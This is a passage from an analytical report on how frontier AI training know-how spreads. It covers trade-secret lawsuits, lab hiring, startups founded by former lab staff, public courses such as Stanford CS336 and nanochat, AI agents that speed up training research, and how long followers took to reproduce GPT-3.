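The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Shlegeris was estimating how long secrets last, while Aschenbrenner and Amodei were describing how much a secret is worth until others learn it. If the 2.5 months applied to training methods, and these improved threefold a year, the insider's advantage would be equivalent to having about 27% more compute, which is worth a lot of money on a billion-dollar budget. A ten-month advantage, about as long as OpenAI kept o1 secret, would be equivalent to having about 2.6 times as much compute.

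The main question is whether the leading labs still have secrets that last for many months. Aschenbrenner expected these labs to be years ahead, but Shlegeris thought there were probably fewer important secrets than before, partly because competition forced companies to release models quickly. He expected this to change if one company pulled far ahead, since it could then delay its releases.

### What the law lets people take with them

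A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not know it. American law forbids employees to take trade secrets to a new job but lets them keep using their general skill and experience. The difference is clear when someone copies files, but much less clear when an engineer remembers that a certain data filter made the model worse.

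Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported her finding that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

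The amended complaint focused on Xuechen Li, an xAI engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4. Lin dismissed the case permanently on 15 June. She wrote that xAI had not shown that OpenAI got Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), she warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about past work.

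OpenAI said that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI had sued Li separately, and that case was still active in June. Li denied wrongdoing.

Prosecutors had more success against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took thousands of pages of confidential documents about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. He joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began the thefts in 2022, while a Chinese technology start-up was trying to hire him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

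In August the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions but let his trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding appealed. The State Department later imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

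These cases suggest that the law can punish someone who copies documents but does little to stop the spread of know-how that people carry in their heads. Ding left evidence of what he had taken, but a researcher who joins a competitor and quietly steers its team away from an experiment that failed at the old lab may leave none, even if the failure was legally a trade secret. The laser builders Collins studied learned most from visits and conversations, and the xAI ruling leaves companies free to ask recruits about their past work.

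### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta shows how quickly a company can catch up with experienced hires and plenty of money. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did badly. In mid-2025 Meta hired heavily from rival labs and set up a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment.

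The group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, nine months after the group was formed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines the results of several tests into its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points on the index, behind only three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The larger of the two Llama 4 models had scored 18.

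Muse Spark was weaker at some of the most valuable tasks. *Life After Llama* reported that it did well on health questions and images but fell short in coding and long agent tasks. On a test of professional tasks, it scored 1,427 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1,676.

The group then improved its model quickly, but so did its competitors. By July the April model scored only 43 points on Artificial Analysis' index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) put the new version at 51, nine points behind Anthropic's best model. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put the next version at 54, compared with a top score of 61. So Meta took about nine months to produce a competitive model, and after 13 months it was still somewhat behind the best.

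Nine months is near the short end of the seven to sixteen months that published methods took to reach another developer's large model. Since planning and training alone take months, nine months may be close to the shortest possible time. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, Meta completely overhauled its pretraining software during that period and greatly improved efficiency. It therefore did more than add a few secrets to its old process.

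This gain fits Aschenbrenner's view that knowledge from other labs can replace a lot of compute, but it does not prove that the recruits brought the decisive methods. Meta could also read the detailed reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot published during the same period, many of its own engineers had worked on earlier Llama models, and it had far more chips than most labs trying to catch up. A company that hired the same people but had little compute would almost certainly have taken longer.

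Muse Spark, the first model that Meta's new group built, was also the company's first model without downloadable parameters. Meta had given away the Llama models.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek became one of the leading open-weight developers with researchers who had mostly never been affiliated with an American institution. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, April 2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers. Only 24% had ever had an American affiliation, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States.

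The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. It had affiliation data for 271 authors, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them now work in China. These 80 had the highest citation average of any group, at 4,108 each.

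Experience abroad may have mattered more among DeepSeek's central researchers. Johnston and Zegart identified a key team of 31 people who appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them had wholly Chinese careers. The study does not show what researchers learned abroad. Someone could learn a great deal about AI research in a year at an American university without any contact with a frontier training run.

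Even so, the study makes it unlikely that a follower must hire many people from the leading American labs. DeepSeek's staff could learn from published research and then practise on their own models. Each generation was larger than the last, and V3 came out only seven months after V2.

DeepSeek's key team also seems to have stayed together. It had 31 members when the study covered five papers and still had 31 when it covered seven. Meta, by contrast, lost 11 of its 14 Llama authors in a little over two years. DeepSeek sometimes lists authors who have already left, so a few of the 31 may have left. If most stayed, DeepSeek's less experienced researchers could have learned from the same colleagues through several generations of models.

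A registry of everyone who had worked at the leading American labs would have let officials track many of Meta's recruits as they changed employers. But it would have missed at least the 145 DeepSeek authors who had never held a position outside China.

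## Startups founded by former lab staff

A researcher who moves to another large lab can use the chips, data and working software it already has. Startup founders begin with none of these, so the time they take to train a strong model shows how quickly a small group can reproduce frontier training at a new organization.

### How soon the startups caught up

Comparing startups requires a single definition of "near the best of its day". The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. A startup could count as near the best once it has a model within three points of the highest score any model has reached by that date. An easier test to pass is whether the startup has beaten the best model that existed when it was founded.

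| Company | Founding date | Founders' main former labs | Raised in first two years | First large model | Months to come within three points of the best | Months to beat the best model at founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2021 | OpenAI | About $0.7 billion | Claude, March 2023 | 37 | No score |
| Adept | Early 2022 | OpenAI, Google | About $0.4 billion | ACT-1, September 2022 | No score | No score |
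| Inflection | Early 2022 | DeepMind | About $1.5 billion | Inflection-1, June 2023 | No score | No score |
| xAI | March 2023 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | About $12 billion | Grok-1, November 2023 | 28, perhaps 17 | At most 21 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | About $1.2 billion | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 15 | 15 |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | OpenAI | At least $2 billion | Inkling, July 2026 | Not by August 2026 | 17 |

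The 28-month figure for xAI may be too high. Epoch AI scored only the December 2024 version of Grok-2, and by then OpenAI's first reasoning models were well ahead. xAI had released the original Grok-2 in August, when the best score was 130.0. The December version scored 130.8, so if the original was nearly as good, xAI was near the best score after 17 months.

Anthropic's 37 months include a deliberate delay. It had trained an early version of Claude by mid-2022 but did not release it until March 2023.

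The times also depend on the three-point limit. With a six-point limit, Mistral took 10 months, xAI 21 and Anthropic 31, while Thinking Machines still fell short. The scores are uncertain by several points. Mistral Large 2, which brought Mistral within three points of the best, scored 127.5, with a 90% range from 122.6 to 129.2.

Mistral and xAI had an easier target than Thinking Machines. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model had led for much more than three months by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The top score rose by less than four points between the releases of GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2, but by almost 20 between the founding of Thinking Machines and the release of its first model, Inkling. Inkling scored 148.7, six points above the best model of February 2025 but 14 below the best of July 2026.

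On the easier test, the three companies with scores took 15 to 21 months. This may be the more useful measure for a registry, because it shows how soon people who leave a lab can match what the leaders could do when the new company began. But the sample is small, and all three companies had famous founders and plenty of money. They also spent much of that time raising funds, hiring staff and waiting for training runs to finish.

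Companies that caught up did not always keep up. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 on the index in April 2026, about 19 points below the best model available. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place.

### What the founders brought and what they had to buy

Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's largest models. Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had developed OpenAI's early scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute. By December 2021, 11 months after its founding, Anthropic had published research on its own 52-billion-parameter model, almost a third the size of GPT-3.

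Mistral's three founders had equally recent experience. Arthur Mensch had worked on the Chinchilla scaling laws at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had co-written Meta's first Llama paper. The largest model in that paper had 65 billion parameters and scored 109.7 on Epoch AI's index. Five months after its founding, Mistral released a model with only 7 billion parameters that scored 111.8. The founders evidently did not need Meta's code or computers to improve on Llama.

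These startups had to rebuild a great deal, since departing staff may not take a lab's data or software with them. A new company must assemble its own training data, get free software such as Megatron-LM to run reliably on rented chips, and hire engineers who can keep it running. A founder who has already seen a large project succeed knows which parts to build first and whom to hire.

The founders brought experience, but their companies still had to rent or buy compute. xAI acquired the most. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which it later expanded. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the model that brought xAI within three points of the best, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 24 times as many as GPT-4, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. xAI's founding team included experienced researchers from several leading labs, but a team with the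 same skills and Mistral's budget could not have trained that model.

### Thinking Machines loses founders and releases a model

Mira Murati left her job as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team of about 30, many of them from OpenAI. In July 2025 the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), this was a record for a seed round (a startup's first major funding), and the company had not released a model or product at the time.

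Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker lets customers fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further for a particular task. Running it probably gave the company's engineers useful practice with large models before their own model was ready.

Competitors soon began hiring the founders of Mira Murati's startup. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that at least two other researchers left that week. A former OpenAI researcher told them that money was the main reason. New labs can offer shares that may become very valuable, but Meta, Google and OpenAI can pay far more in cash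 or shares that staff can sell sooner. Kahn and Goldman suggested that limited access to chips and uncertainty about products may also have played a part.

Despite these departures, the company released Inkling as an open-weight model on 15 July 2026, six months after Zoph and Metz left and 17 months after the company's founding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, about three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

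Thinking Machines said its Inkling model was not the strongest available and recommended it to customers who wanted a model to adapt. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave it 41 points on the firm's index, three more than the previous best American open-weight model, from Nvidia. That was ten points below Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, released six days earlier, and 19 below the best model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Inkling solved 54% of the problems, compared with 80% for Claude Fable 5.

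Inkling also shows how much a startup can take from published work. Its mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3, including the 256 experts per layer and the adjustable bias in the router. Axios reported that the company used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. A company led by OpenAI's former technology chief therefore relied partly on Chinese designs and model outputs that were available to anyone. The founders' experience helped them choose and combine these methods, but it is hard to tell how much of the result came from secrets learned at OpenAI.

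The company used fairly little compute by the standards of 2026. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token:

$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

This is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but it excludes reinforcement learning and all the experiments. Thinking Machines should have much more compute in the future. According to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026), it has committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems from early 2027, a scale that only the largest labs have approached. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) put the cost of that commitment at tens of billions of dollars.

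Thinking Machines Lab was still improving its methods after losing several of its founders. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) appeared on 5 November, less than four months after the release of its first model, Inkling. The new model has fewer parameters but performs better, which the company attributes to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run. In the company's test of writing fast programs for AI chips, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

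Wikipedia's article *Thinking Machines Lab* lists the company's staff as 100 in 2026, so most of them joined after its founding. A registry of the original team would show Zoph and Metz returning to OpenAI but omit any newcomers who learned to train a large model by working on Inkling.

### Companies that were absorbed or released nothing

Inflection came close to the frontier but did not survive as an independent developer of leading models. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, formerly of DeepMind, founded it with the investor Reid Hoffman. In March 2024 the company announced Inflection-2.5 and said it reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance on a set of tests with 40% of the training compute. If those figures were right, Inflection had nearly matched GPT-4 about two years after its founding. Epoch AI's index does not include the model, so it has no score to compare with those of the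 other startups. Later in March, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff.

Adept had the narrower aim of training models to operate ordinary software for office workers. David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI and Google, founded it with Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, who had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design used in nearly all language models. Despite its distinguished founders and $400 million in funding, Adept never produced a general model close to the best, though it was not trying to build the same thing as Anthropic or Mistral. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of the team.

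Vaswani and Parmar had already left Adept to found another startup, Essential AI. Axios reported that Nvidia hired the Essential AI team, including Vaswani, in June 2026. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and some of his colleagues from Character.ai, the chatbot company he co-founded.

When a large company absorbs a startup, the know-how usually survives because the staff take their experience to their new employer. Colleagues who do not get an offer may take theirs elsewhere. A registry would lose track of this second group if it recorded only the startup's founders, and of everyone if it removed people when their company closed.

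Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and raised $1 billion later that year, but it had released no model by January 2026, according to Kahn and Goldman. By then, Meta had hired one of its co-founders, Daniel Gross. Sutskever had said that the company might not release anything until it had found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable, so the lack of a product does not show that his team could not train a model.

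### The startups of 2026

Several of the newest companies are not trying to build a conventional language model. One is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). An entrepreneur friend of Silver's set up the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January after leaving DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed round in European history.

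Ineffable aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, through reinforcement learning. Four of the six co-founders who joined in 2026 came from DeepMind, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best human players. Scores on language-model tests might be a poor measure of the company's progress, especially in its first few years.

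Discovery Loop, announced in August, was founded by Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all from Google. Kumar (2026), in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*, reported that they plan to speed up scientific research by having AI run thousands of experiments at once. They are also interested in using AI to build better AI. The founders did not disclose how much they had raised, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the investors.

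Of these newer companies, only Thinking Machines has released general models that outsiders can compare with the frontier. But a company's aim is a poor guide to what its staff can do. Dean and Vinyals helped lead Google's work on Gemini, so they would belong on a registry of people able to train frontier models even if Discovery Loop never trained one. A registry limited to the staff of companies that sell such models would omit them.

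## Online courses, public tutorials and AI assistants

Researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs or found companies. Public courses and tutorials instead train newcomers, most of whom have never worked at a leading lab. AI models can also do part of the work for people who have not learned how.

### What students build at Stanford

The most thorough public course is probably Stanford CS336, in which students build a language model from scratch in about ten weeks. In 2026 Stanford put the lectures on YouTube and the assignments online.

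Students first write the basic parts of a language model, including the tokenizer and the optimizer, and train a very small model. In the second assignment, they measure which operations take the most time and make the model run faster. They write their own version of FlashAttention-2, which calculates attention in small blocks so that the chip moves less data in and out of slow memory, and they spread the training over several chips.

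In the third assignment, students request results from a training service and fit a scaling law to them. In the fourth, they filter raw pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and remove duplicates to produce training data. This gives them some practice in the data work that DeepSeek's reports barely describe.

In the last assignment of Stanford's CS336, students train a model to reason about mathematics. The 2025 handout, *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)*, requires them to program GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, and apply it to one of Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. They also train the Qwen model on reasoning written by R1. The models that students built earlier in the course are far too weak for this exercise. Even the Qwen model is too small to show the benefit of using the two methods in sequence, as DeepSeek did with R1, so students try each separately.

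Someone studying alone can rent a suitable chip, such as Nvidia's B200, which cost about $5 to $7.50 an hour in March 2026. *Study Notes*, a blog series about the course, describes running the GRPO exercise on two rented chips and raising the Qwen model's accuracy from about 6% to about 25%. The learner practises the whole procedure, but part of a gain like this may come from the model getting used to the prompt. According to the handout, researchers found that the same model, given only the question, did about as well as it did after more than 100 steps of reinforcement learning with R1's prompt.

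### Training a small chatbot for $48

Andrej Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is free software for training a small chatbot. Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, kept the code short enough for one person to read, but it covers every main stage from the tokenizer to the chat window. The user chooses the number of layers in the network, and the software calculates the other settings, such as learning rates and training length.

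By March 2026 the software could train a model that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, in about two hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Renting the machine for that long cost about $48. OpenAI needed 168 hours and about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019.

Karpathy and other contributors compete to reduce the training time, which fell from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02 hours in early March. Most of that drop, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a dataset that Nvidia had released. A good public dataset therefore lets people benefit from someone else's decisions about data without understanding them.

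The result is still a tiny model. Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener. Training it takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 500,000 times as many.

### Guides to training on hundreds of chips

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, has published two long guides to larger projects. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (February 2025) explains how to divide training among many chips and draws on thousands of experiments with up to 512 of them. It includes the method DeepSeek used in V3 to keep chips calculating while they exchange data.

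*The Smol Training Playbook* (October 2025) describes how Hugging Face trained a model with three billion parameters on 384 chips. After about a trillion tokens, the team noticed that the model was performing worse than expected. They found that chips sharing a layer had started from the same random numbers, fixed the bug and restarted training. Labs rarely publish failures like this, and readers can now check for the same mistake on the first day of their own training runs.

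Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote *How to Scale Your Model* (February 2025), which is mainly about Google's chips. It teaches readers to calculate whether arithmetic, memory or communication between chips will slow a model down, and to divide the model among chips to suit. An engineer can do these calculations on paper before renting any chips.

### How soon new methods reach teaching material

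The final assignment of Stanford CS336 (2024) covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, but not how to train models to reason. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason, in September 2024, and Stanford CS336 (2025) set its first assignment on this kind of training in May 2025.

| Method | Early public example | Teaching material | Months between |
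|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a layer's matrices among chips | Megatron-LM, September 2019 | *How to Scale Your Model*, February 2025 | About 65 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | CS336, May 2024 | 28 |
| FlashAttention-2 | Original paper, July 2023 | CS336, April 2025 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | CS336, May 2025 | 8 |
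| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, late 2024 | *nanochat*, October 2025 | 10 to 12 |
| 8-bit training of a very large model | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | *nanochat*, February 2026 | 14 |
| Overlapping calculation and communication | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, February 2025 | 2 |

The longest delays are a poor measure of how fast teachers work, because other material covered the older methods earlier and CS336 did not exist before 2024. The four methods that became public in late 2024 took between two and 14 months to be taught. A published method takes about as long to reach another developer's large model, so a student may learn a new method at about the same time as engineers at a follower lab use it.

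The delay is longer if measured from when a lab first has the method. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, so Stanford students first practised this kind of training roughly a year and a half after OpenAI had it working. OpenAI has never published o1's recipe, so the students also depended on DeepSeek, which had published R1's four months before the assignment. A method that a lab keeps secret reaches a course only if someone outside the lab works it out.

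### What courses cannot teach

Very large training runs break down often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused most of them. At the same rate per chip, a machine with eight chips would run for almost nine months between interruptions, so someone who trains Karpathy's model for two hours will probably never see one.

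Students also miss problems that appear only in large models, such as the instability Moonshot had when it first used Muon to train a trillion-parameter model. Experiments on small models can also be misleading. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who say that many ideas work well in small experiments and then scale poorly. According to a learner's notes on the course's opening lecture, *CS336 Lecture 1*, mostly the mechanics and the way of thinking carry over from small models, because small models do not reproduce everything that frontier models do.

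A course provides little of the personal contact that helped the laser builders Collins studied. Students in Stanford's CS336 in 2025 heard guest lectures from Junyang Lin, of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Mike Lewis, who worked on Meta's Llama models. But a lecture is a poor substitute for months of working beside someone while a large training run goes wrong. Students also have to apply for CS336, because it doesn't have enough compute for everyone who wants to take it.

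The number of people who have watched the lectures or downloaded the code would be a very poor estimate of how many could train a frontier model. Many viewers never do the assignments. Those who finish can probably write most of the code for a small model and would be useful junior members of a training team. They would still need to work on several runs of increasing size before they could lead one on thousands of chips. Rethink Priorities estimated that even replicating GPT-3 required a team with experience of large models.

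### AI agents that reproduce and improve training code

The CS336 staff forbid students to have AI solve the assignments. They also strongly encourage students to turn off AI autocomplete because they have found that it makes engaging deeply with the material much harder. People outside the course can use as much AI as they like. They may end up with a working model but little new skill, which may be enough for a company that wants the model.

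CORE-Bench is one of several tests of how well AI agents can do this work. An agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later.

Rebuilding a result from a description is harder. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests AI agents on records from a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. By May 2025, people had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three. In each of 19 tasks, the agent gets the code behind one record and has to match the next. It may also get a hint, ranging from pseudocode (an outline of the program) to a description like one in a research paper. The reasoning models of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

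OpenAI's PaperBench, published in April 2025, tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent in the main test scored 21%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for the best model. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

By early 2026, AI agents could find ways to speed up model training on their own. Karpathy had one work for two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the changes made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. The agent was doing the kind of trial and error that takes up much of a lab's compute, though on a tiny scale.

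In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public project that trains small models quickly. He wrote on Hacker News that the agent tuned the existing settings and also wrote new code to change the network's design, and that some of those changes helped. Training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. The agent had moved methods from one project to another, which is usually an engineer's job, without anyone changing employer or reading the other project's code.

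But Karpathy is an expert, and he chose the task and the measure of success. Expertise still seems to help people get more from AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People usually decided what to do and left Claude to decide how. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction.

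AI is also improving at choosing what to try next. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This skill is close to the tacit knowledge that makes experienced researchers valuable to competitors. But choosing one step is easier than running a project for months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including the two that led its index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

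### How much research AI does at Anthropic

The clearest figures on AI's role inside a leading lab come from Anthropic. In September, Campbell reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, up from below 1% in February (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. In August, no category was rated as done entirely by AI, but AI was at least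 a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

The estimate depends on Claude's judgment of its own contribution. It also does not measure how much of Anthropic's progress came from the 26%, since one good decision by a researcher can matter more than a hundred routine experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

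METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has studied a related question, how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Its staff spent 11 weeks with the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but said this was very uncertain.

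When every developer's models were included, the increase was only 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models less to benchmarks than others did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

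When a leading lab progresses faster, a course that lags behind it by a given time leaves out more. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast, a course that is eight months behind the company leaves out as much progress as one that was 16 months behind before the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial reason to withhold too much, and readers cannot tell whether it did. If its explanation is right, even a description of how it speeds up its research would give useful know-how to labs that trail it.

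### Does using a model help rivals rebuild it?

Follower labs can use Claude and other leading models like anyone else, but this does not give them the methods used to train those models. Training changes a model's parameters but does not store a description of the training in them. Most of what a model can explain about training comes from public papers, code and tutorials, and a lab can keep its internal documents out of the training data. Someone who asked Claude for Anthropic's data mixture would probably get public information or a guess.

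A capable model can still help a follower rediscover a method by running experiments. This should work best for methods that also improve small models. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Karpathy puts the price of a machine with eight H100s at $24 an hour, so two days of experiments would cost about $1,150. A secret of only a few lines of code, like the ones Amodei said were worth $100 million, would be hard to protect if an agent could find it that cheaply.

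Other methods are harder for followers to discover because their benefits appear only at large scale. Scher also cites research finding that the benefits of several important innovations depend on how much compute the developer uses. An AI agent may propose such a method, but a follower without thousands of chips cannot test whether it works.

A follower can also train on a leading model's answers, as CS336 students do with R1's reasoning. This copies some of the model's ability without revealing how its developer produced it. Public models therefore make it easier to train a good model and to find some secrets by trial and error, but they reveal little about their developers' large-scale methods.

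If an open-weight model became good enough to do much of this research, anyone with the chips to run it could use it to help. Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, and they would not appear on a list of people.

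## How long followers took to reproduce specific methods

A method's reproduction time is the number of months between its first demonstration and a follower's comparable result. Former employees, published papers and AI agents can shorten it, but a follower first has to decide the method is worth copying.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. In Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities, the first model better than GPT-3 was DeepMind's Gopher, finished seven months later. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders did not know that a rival had overtaken GPT-3. DeepMind had also begun building larger language models before GPT-3 came out, so Gopher was only partly a response to it.

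Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3. It released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Its accuracy averaged about 2% lower than GPT-3's across 14 tests, just within Cottier's limit for a replication. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to copy GPT-3, but its largest model had only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many.

By then other developers had built nine models of similar design and scale without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. Cottier was 85% confident that in the first two years every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one. He found none that a university, a very small company or a government lab had made alone.

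Compute was the biggest obstacle for followers. Cottier estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 times. Expertise in training large models was the next biggest obstacle. Data and ideas were much less of a problem, because data was fairly cheap and most ideas were public.

Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, partly because it could use newer Nvidia chips that were up to six times as efficient. Its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Cottier estimated that the whole OPT project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, so most of the 23 months had passed before Meta's team began.

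Weaker teams lost more time when information was missing. Cottier's best guess was that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. EleutherAI saved about a month by using the settings in OpenAI's paper instead of searching for its own.

### AlphaFold 2

Academics came close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 without seeing its full method. DeepMind showed its results at a protein-prediction contest in late 2020. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind's detailed paper came out.

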